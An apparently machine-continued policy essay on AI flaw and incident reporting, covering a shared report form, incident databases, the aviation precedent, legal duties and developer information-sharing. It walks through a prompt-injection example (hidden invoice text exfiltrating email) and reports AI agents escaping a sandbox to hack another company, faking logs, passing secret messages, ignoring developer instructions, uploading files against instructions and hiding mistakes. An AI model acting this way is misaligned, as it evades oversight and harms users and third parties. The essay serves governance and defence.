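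Eight developers have a reporting process, but this does not show that anyone uses it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the eight, yet there is little evidence that developers warn one another.

The paper groups the difficulties into five design problems:

- Researchers cannot find the right channel or learn what will happen to a report. Many did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.
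- The systems differ on what they accept, and they classify flaws and harms in incompatible ways.
- The forms ask for different things and often omit what the recipient needs. Claude, for instance, comes in many versions and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
- Reports rarely travel beyond the first recipient, and there is no common format that software can read.
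- Few forms warn people about material that is illegal even to possess, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A researcher could commit a crime by attaching the evidence.

Between June and August 2025, the team showed early versions of its own form to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from incident databases, security coordinators, bounty platforms and similar bodies. Security researchers tried the form on flaws they had already found. The researchers wanted a short form, but the people who would receive the reports wanted more detail.

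One objection was that the label "policy violations" sounded like a confession by the reporter, so the team changed it to "potential policy violations". Academics pointed out that flattery may do little harm to one user but a great deal across a society, and the form now covers individual and societal harm separately. Most of the experts came from North America and Europe, so the form may suit researchers elsewhere less well.

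### One flaw, several recipients

An invented case shows how FLARE-AI works. A researcher finds that a line of white text on a white invoice can make an AI assistant send its user's recent emails to a stranger. Using test accounts, she tries it 50 times on each of three assistants from different developers. It works 30 times on the first, 21 on the second and 6 on the third.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. As far as she knows, the flaw hasn't caused harm, but an attacker could use it, so this is a vulnerability report. If criminals had already used the trick, it would be a security incident. A flaw that has harmed nobody and is of no use to an attacker would be a hazard. If the flaw had involved child sexual abuse material, the form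 would have directed her to the proper authorities and not accepted the report.

The researcher must then fill in six fields: an identifier for herself, the systems affected, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. The form has up to 30 fields but hides those that do not apply. She adds the steps to reproduce the attack, her three success rates and her plan to publish in 90 days. Because she has named the products, the form shows her the developers' policies that the behaviour may breach.

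FLARE-AI turns a researcher's answers into a JSON-LD file, in which every item carries a standard label. A recipient's software can then extract the affected system, the severity and the planned publication date without anyone retyping them, and convert the report to the layout of its own database. The researcher can download the file without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI does not store reports on its server by default.

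If she wants to send the report, she can choose from a list of recipients on the last page, which preselects those that match it. These would include the three developers and a security coordinator. She can remove any of them or add a fourth developer whose assistant she has not tested. The designers intend developers to receive the full technical details and public databases only what is safe to publish. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in a dozen organisations' separate forms could take a day or more.

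The CERT Coordination Center can reach companies that the person reporting a flaw could not have listed. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports sent there arrive in VINCE, where the center's experts review them. If a report warrants it, they contact the affected developers and the firms that have built products on the same models, and they can issue a CVE number. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI team, says someone who finds a flaw in one system is usually "not looking across all the vendors". Through this link, an existing institution could do much of the work that the 2025 paper planned for a new one, at least for security flaws.

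FLARE-AI is not yet a full service. Its developers worked with CERT, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of these have committed to connect to it, and CERT's platform is connected. When the public demonstration opened on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it gave researchers a file and a list of places to send it.

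At publication, no one had measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps developers fix them sooner. The authors leave this to future research. The evidence so far is feedback from experts who tried early versions, which can show that a form is usable but not that developers will act on the reports they receive.

### Leaks, floods and disputes

A collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not keeping reports, but every recipient still holds a copy. Suppose each of 12 recipients has a 2% chance of leaking a report before the flaw is fixed. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Telling only one developer reduces the risk to 2%, but leaves the other 11 exposed to anyone else who discovers the flaw. Wide sharing therefore makes most sense for flaws that other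 people will probably find soon. For a rare and very dangerous flaw, telling the worst-affected developers first may be safer.

The US government has begun a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response to software vulnerabilities. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, but they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

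Large numbers of machine-written reports are already a problem in ordinary software. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he shows a report that describes a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. He received so many such reports that he ended curl's bug bounty on 1 February 2026. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar influx, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). At Apple, the volume of such reports hid a serious flaw, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026).

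Better AI has not removed the burden of assessing bug reports. By September 2026, few of the reports to curl were nonsense, but the project still received a great many. Several people would run the same tools and report the same bug, and many of the bugs were real but did not affect security. Stenberg needs hours or days to assess each report, and the better ones take longer.

FLARE-AI could make this worse by making it easy to send one report to many organisations. If a false report takes two hours to reject and goes to 12 organisations, it wastes 24 hours of skilled work. Researchers the team consulted warned of large numbers of reports that differ only in a few words of the prompt, and suggested software that groups them by meaning. Developers can also rerun a submitted prompt automatically to check the claimed success rate. A coordinator that checks each report once before anyone else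 reads it would probably work better, but that would need a larger staff and would recreate the central store of flaws that FLARE-AI avoids.

A developer may reject even a genuine, well-documented report because it does not regard the behaviour as a flaw. In the invented case, the hidden text worked on the second assistant in 21 of 50 attempts, or 42%, which would fall short of the 50% that OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents requires. Yet an attacker who sent five such invoices would succeed at least once about 93% of the time, if the attempts were independent. A threshold spares the developer from investigating flukes, but 50% is very high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat.

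The dispute over jailbreaks has higher stakes. Google's view, which Piao and colleagues used as their title, is that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" and should be reported through a separate channel. That is fair when a jailbreak only makes a chatbot swear. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of an alleged jailbreak, days after the model's launch. One of the article's authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple tricks that were already public.

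Piao and colleagues also compared vendors' policies with 320 real incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Most incidents concerned the content that AI systems produced, while the policies dealt mainly with technical vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI accepts reports of both kinds, but its creators concede that any definition of a flaw involves a judgement about how AI ought to behave. A shared form can present that judgement to a dozen developers at once, but each can still decline to fix anything.

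## Incident databases and duties to report

A developer cannot dismiss an incident report as easily as a flaw report, because the event has already happened. But someone has to learn of the event before they can report it. The people who run voluntary registers learn of most incidents from the press. The EU and California now also require some developers to report the most serious incidents to an authority, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

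### From a news story to a coded entry

Partnership on AI founded the AI Incident Database, the best-known voluntary register. Anyone can submit a link to a published account of an event, such as an article about a lawyer who cited court cases invented by a chatbot. An editor checks that an AI system was involved and that harm occurred or nearly occurred. If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the article to the existing entry, so an incident can have dozens of articles and still count once. Otherwise the editor opens a new entry and records who built the system, who used it and whom it allegedly harmed. Researchers can then add codes from a standard classification, such as those for the industry or the type of harm. By mid-2026 the database held at least 1,361 incidents.

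The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that leaves most of this work to software. In August 2026 the software processed news that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks. The resulting entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), classifies the event as an "AI hazard" rather than an incident, on the grounds that future harm to health, security or communities had become more likely but none had occurred yet. The software also coded the event by industry, affected group and type of harm. It listed business as the affected group and reputational and economic damage as the harm, which hardly fits its own reasoning about health and communities.

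The OECD also classifies a research finding as a hazard in a second entry, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025). A count of hazards therefore includes both company reorganisations and laboratory results, and a developer can raise it by publishing more safety research.

CSET (2025) notes that the few independent databases rely mainly on news and other public accounts. This can badly distort the counts. Suppose that in one year AI systems wrongly refuse 1,000 people a welfare benefit and produce 1,000 fake videos of politicians. If journalists cover one refusal in 500 and one video in five, the database will contain 2 refusals and 200 videos, although the two harms are equally common. If journalists tire of the videos the next year and cover only one in 20, the count will drop to 50 even if the number of videos hasn't changed.

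Journalists also cannot cover what a company keeps secret. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, but the public did not learn of OpenAI's involvement until Reuters reported it in September.

Incident registers, like user complaints, are more useful for showing that a kind of harm exists than for counting cases. Each entry links to accounts that anyone can check. Capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both missed, would not work here because it requires independent lists and the registers draw on the same newspapers.

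CSET had earlier proposed combining reports from organisations required by law to submit them, organisations that submit them voluntarily, and members of the public, including journalists. Its survey found only two organisations actively collecting AI incident reports from the public. Most proposals for better voluntary reporting use aviation as an example.

### How aviation learns from near misses

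On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding a reporting system and asking the space agency NASA to run it. Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to tell NASA about mistakes and close calls. An analyst reads each report and may phone the sender for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender, adds the rest to a public database, and alerts the FAA or the industry if the problem looks urgent.

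Senders also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may not use a report against its sender unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still find the pilot at fault. But it will waive the penalty if the pilot reported the violation within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years.

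*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries. It counts near misses as incidents, though it found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It also considers whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same class as aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research, and calls for a legal duty to report.

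Much of aviation's approach to incident reporting would suit AI. Near misses are more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner. Because some flaws transfer between models, companies can learn from each other's near misses, as TWA could have learned from United's. Engineers may also speak more freely to a body that cannot punish anyone.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide for reports about frontier models than for pilots' reports. With the airline and flight number removed, a pilot's report could describe any of thousands of flights. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account of an unreleased agent escaping from a particular kind of test could identify the company even without its name. A pilot can also describe a close call from memory, while the person who knows about an AI incident is usually an employee who needs the company's logs to explain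 it.

Pilots usually notice when they have nearly hit something, and they have a strong personal interest in preventing a repeat. But an AI near miss can go unnoticed in a log that nobody reads. Publishing its details can also show criminals how to cause the same failure, which is rarely a risk when a pilot reports misreading an approach chart. Aviation's voluntary reports also supplement a system of licences, inspections and compulsory accident investigations that AI does not have.

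### What the law requires

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk: applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to share lessons with other developers |
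| EU, high-risk systems: postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Death or serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Certain other public authorities |
| California, SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Other parts of government, if officials pass it on; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
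| New York, RAISE Act: in force from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Other agencies, if officials pass it on; anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, mostly models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, also requires signatories to explain the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after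 that.

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for these systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). For now, a company whose hiring tool rejects people because of their ethnicity does not have to report the problem under these rules.

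California and New York use almost the same definition of a critical safety incident, which stands in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It covers four kinds of event:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident
- loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury
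- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Both laws apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. For smaller models, California merely encourages developers to report. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold excluded the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. Better training methods could also produce more capable models below the threshold.

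California's form collects very little information. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the state must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Another developer could not learn much from these answers, even if the state shared them. New York requires the same four items, but according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state's new office can make further rules, including on what developers must supply after an incident.

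Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws. The yearly summaries will combine incidents and leave out names and trade secrets, but with so few developers and such a narrow definition, there may be only two or three incidents to combine. A summary detailed enough to help other developers would probably reveal whose incidents they were.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but think California must still ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a report.

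Congress could replace this patchwork. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a frontier AI bill with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Both state laws already allow officials to accept reports made under federal rules instead, if those rules are at least as strict.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the test's answers. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

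Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. It is less clear whether the fourth kind, deception, applied. According to Mission Local, the evaluation group METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. But the exception covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A stricter official might have rejected the exception, though the state would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

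Legislators had chosen this narrow scope. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one amendment to the bill limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Cal OES told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because that state's definition has the same gap.

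The EU's rules did better, since a serious cybersecurity breach can trigger a report even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share lessons with competitors.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a company met the deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the German website but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI argued that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed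 the EU's code, which sets deadlines. The article accepts that the two events differed, since the company had seen the website incident more as a research finding than a security breach. If a duty to report depends on a company recognising a security breach, it can easily miss an event that staff regard as research.

Hugging Face gave the first public warning, which did not result from any of these duties. It detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the breach to its own test. A developer's time limit for reporting usually starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it may never start if nobody can tell whose agents were responsible.

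By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, published its brief on 18 September 2026. Its author, Zaheed Kara, recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
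2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible
5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

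The first two would have closed the gap in California's law that left the Hugging Face breach uncovered. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which knew an automated attacker was in its systems but not whose it was. The fifth matters because agents can tamper with their own records, so an investigator needs copies the agents could not reach.

A duty to report near misses could easily produce too many reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and in one of every 100,000 the agent tries something forbidden and a safeguard stops it. That is ten near misses a day, or 3,650 a year, from one company. Most would probably be similar, and a small state office would face the same problem as the maintainers of curl. A workable rule might require immediate reports only for new kinds of near miss and those stopped by the last safeguard, with periodic totals for the rest.

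The seventh recommendation does the most to pool knowledge. A report that stays with one authority may help that authority supervise one company, but it does not warn engineers at other companies whose systems have the same weakness.

### OpenAI's voluntary process

After the news about the German website, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a procedure and disclosed six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them.

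An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys and made up figures it could not get. Models also uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In a separate case, agents working together uploaded a workbook in the same way, despite instructions to use only local files. Models also used an internal software store as a message board to exchange answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate.

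Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve other companies | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

An OpenAI employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. The company may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons.

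These targets are a great improvement on earlier practice, since the earliest of the six incidents dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the disclosures. The disclosures also went further than American law required, as probably none of the six incidents met California's definition. Other developers can still learn from them. For example, any company whose models share a software store during training can check whether the models leave each other messages there.

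The weakness is that OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and which track it belongs on. Cases involving other companies, which are often the most important to outsiders, will generally go on the track without a fixed target. Nobody outside OpenAI can penalise it for missing a deadline or never publishing a case. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework, and that it hoped to inform one. Competitors could copy the format, but if each sets its own criteria, the totals will not be comparable.

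### Singapore's proposal for an international pilot

A company's process covers only what the company sees. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, raised this problem on 28 October 2026 at an online meeting on frontier AI hosted by Norway and Finland and involving the European Commission and 22 countries. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong said that governments get what they know about the safety of these models from the developers. But the businesses and governments that use the models also encounter serious failures and near misses, which existing rules may not require anyone to report.

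Wong proposed that interested countries first agree on incident categories and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange that information securely, and use the results to decide whether a wider system made sense. Like many others, he took aviation as the model. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, his digital minister, Josephine Teo, had drawn the same comparison at a summit session in February, where the head of the OECD also called for coordinated incident reporting.

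Starting with categories is sensible, because countries that classify incidents differently cannot add up their reports. Suppose a bank in Singapore and a hospital in Norway each see an agent delete records after misreading the same kind of instruction. Either case alone would look like a local mistake, but with matching categories someone could notice the pattern and ask the developer about it. Wong's proposal leaves open who would hold the reports and who would contact the developer. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so without help from those companies or their governments, the participants could learn that a model fails but often not why.

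### Whether a duty to report discourages looking

Critics fear that a duty to report will make companies look less hard for incidents, and the law gives some grounds for this. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how carefully the developer must search its logs. New York's rule is slightly stricter because its 72-hour period also starts when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Even so, evidence in logs that the company never reads does not start the 72 hours.

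Companies that do look for incidents may also suffer for it. Imagine that two developers each have 50 near misses a year. One monitors its agents closely and finds and reports 40, while the other finds and reports five. Anyone comparing the reports would think the more careful company seems eight times as dangerous. In one real case, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led to an investigation by California's attorney general. KQED noted at the time that other developers' silence did not show that they had had no such incidents.

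Fines are unlikely to ensure that developers report incidents. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the large developers it applies to. A lawsuit or a damaging news story could cost a company much more, so a developer that cared only about money might risk the fine rather than report an incident.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, but sanctioning them if they misreport deliberately or through negligence. GovAI makes a similar argument in its call to try out safe harbours.

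The case for protecting companies that report is strongest for internal near misses, because outsiders are unlikely to discover them and the company can safely stay silent. The case is much weaker when an outsider suffers harm. Hugging Face noticed the breach without OpenAI's help, and a developer in that position gains little by not looking, since the victim may announce the incident first. Hugging Face should also keep its right to sue. Aviation's protections similarly exclude accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. A safe harbour for AI would need the same limits, or a company could run a reckless test and escape the consequences by reporting it promptly.

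Protection removes a reason to hide incidents, but it does not make anyone search for them. A regulator could measure how well each company detects near misses by having an outside evaluator stage 20 harmless ones in its systems. If the careful company in the example caught 16 of them, or 80%, its 40 reports would suggest about 50 real near misses. If the other caught two, or 10%, its five reports would also suggest about 50. The estimates would be rough, and would be valid only if the staged events were as hard to spot as the real ones. But they would keep the careful company from seeming worse because it searched harder, and give the other a reason to improve its monitoring.

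## What rival developers tell one another and governments

Incident-reporting laws require companies to report failures to an authority, but they don't require anyone to warn other companies whose models may fail in the same way. A developer usually learns of a flaw in a rival's model only if the rival, which competes with it for customers and staff, chooses to share it.

### Why each company gains by staying silent

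Suppose company A discovers that a common way of training agents also teaches them to hide their mistakes. A can fix its own agents and say nothing. If it warns company B, B avoids the same failure and saves weeks of work, which it can spend on catching up with A. The warning also creates a dated record that A knew about the problem, which a harmed customer could use in court. To be useful, the warning has to explain how A trains its agents, which may be a trade secret.

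Suppose, for illustration, that each company has one warning to give, which costs $3 million to send and is worth $10 million to the company that receives it.

| | B warns A | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A warns B | Each gains $7 million | A loses $3 million, B gains $10 million |
| A stays silent | A gains $10 million, B loses $3 million | Neither gains anything |

A is $3 million better off staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both stay silent, although each would have gained $7 million if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

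The incentives differ for disasters that would hurt the whole industry. If B's model helped someone make a biological weapon, governments might restrict A's models too, so A could gain from warning B even if B never shared anything in return. Rivals should therefore be more willing to share what they know about catastrophic misuse than about everyday failures that embarrass only the company responsible.

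Reciprocity also helps. Suppose the companies exchange warnings every quarter and exclude any company they catch withholding one. A company that withholds a warning saves $3 million once but, if caught, loses $7 million in every later quarter. If it expects the exchange to last ten more quarters, withholding loses money on average when the chance of getting caught exceeds 3 ÷ 70, or about 4%. If it expects only one more quarter, the threshold is about 43%. Withholding is difficult to detect, because a company that hides a flaw looks just like one that has not found any.

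Confidentiality agreements make sending a warning less risky, since they can stop the recipient from publishing it or using it in a product. A neutral intermediary could reduce the risk further by checking each warning and removing the sender's name before passing it on, although recipients could often guess the sender, as with incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to calculate the risks of AI. Participants wanted an intermediary independent of both government and industry, and pointed to NASA's reporting system for pilots. Jackson and colleagues also see a need for an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, the kind of body through which banks and power companies already exchange security warnings.

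A legal duty to warn competitors would work differently, by fining companies that withhold warnings. If the authorities caught one in ten companies that withheld a warning, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to outweigh the $3 million saved by staying silent. California's law caps penalties at $1 million, far below that amount.

### What competition law allows

Rivals who talk to one another also have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, whatever their benefits, and judge most other agreements by their effects. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit pays three times the damage it caused.

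Telling a rival about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk, because it doesn't raise prices or reduce what customers can buy. In 2014 the US competition authorities said they did not expect properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats to cause antitrust problems. But engineers who meet to discuss a flaw might also mention prices or launch dates, which rivals are not supposed to coordinate. Agreeing not to release models until they pass a shared safety test is riskier still, because it delays products.

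Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when the benefits are clear. An article in Lawfare summarises proposals for legal safe harbours that would protect responsible coordination. A later Lawfare article considers the hardest case, in which several companies agree to pause development. It quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. This condition is sensible, since a company that paused alone would fall behind, but it also makes the pause look like an agreement to limit output.

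OpenAI seems less worried about competition law. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that it could coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety without a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the proposal said it had become part of the annual defense bill.

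Lehane may well be right about exchanging warnings, but a statement from one company's policy chief does not bind a court or reassure another company's lawyers. The exemption would give firmer protection for the subjects it lists. It would do less for unforeseen kinds of failure, because a company could not be sure that the list covered what it had observed.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

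Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a place for companies to discuss the safety of the most capable models. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the agreement. The six participants in what the Forum calls a pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

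Members can share three kinds of information. The first is about vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second is about threats, meaning the people who try to steal or tamper with models and the methods they use. The third is about "capabilities of concern", meaning capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

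A company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security. For example, it can add the reported attack to its tests, repair its own systems, or train its model on artificial examples that address a known weakness. This rule protects the sender from rivals that want to copy its product, but nobody can fully enforce it. If a company reports that its unreleased model has learned to plan cyberattacks, its rivals also learn that such a model is possible, and their engineers cannot set that knowledge aside in their other work.

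The brief does not explain what happens to a warning after a member sends it. The Forum has built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but the public does not know whether a member can send a warning anonymously, whether anyone checks it, or how quickly the others must respond.

The public also knows very little about how much members use the agreement. The Forum calls the first year promising and reports concrete safety improvements across member firms, but it gives no examples and does not say how many warnings members sent. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of such warnings, though a confidential exchange leaves little evidence even when it works. The Forum could publish each year how many warnings members sent in each category and how many recipients found the same flaw in their own models. These totals need not identify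 anyone, and they would be the first systematic figures on how often different companies' models share a flaw.

The agreement's limited membership also reduces its value. The developer xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong to the pilot, although a flaw that appears in the six member companies' models may well appear in theirs. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, is not a member either, so a warning that circulated only among the six would not have reached it. The Forum wants to add other frontier companies and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

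The three categories suit dangers people already recognise. Suppose an engineer notices that a model writes slightly differently when it works with copies of itself, and cannot say whether this matters. The observation is not clearly a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability, yet two other companies may have seen the same thing. The Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that vague mandates lead to recipients getting too much irrelevant material. A narrow scope is a reasonable way to keep busy security teams involved, but it makes the agreement poorly suited to finding unknown risks. A separate monthly meeting for unexplained observations would take little effort and would not interfere with urgent warnings.

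### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's brief distinguishes information sharing from two other activities that people often confuse with it.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After a defined event, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Between whom | Developers, researchers and governments, in every direction | Usually from a developer to an authority | Mainly the affected company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
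| Purpose | To learn and prevent | To inform and allow oversight | To contain the damage and recover |

If an agent escapes from a test and starts copying another company's files, shutting it down and preserving the logs is incident response. Notifying the European AI Office within the legal deadline is incident reporting. Explaining to rival developers how the agent escaped, so they can close the same gap, is information sharing.

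A badly designed rule for one kind of information sharing can discourage another. For example, companies would tell their rivals less about suspicious events if doing so automatically triggered a duty to report them to a regulator. A duty to report also achieves little if the authority receiving the report has nobody who can act on it.

The Forum argues that companies should share most near misses voluntarily rather than be required to report them. GovAI, as the previous section described, wants reporting duties to cover near misses. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in the answer. Their worry about a flood of minor reports is still reasonable. But if companies can keep near misses within a private exchange that publishes no figures, nobody outside it can tell whether they share them at all.

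### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange by testing each other's models. Each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

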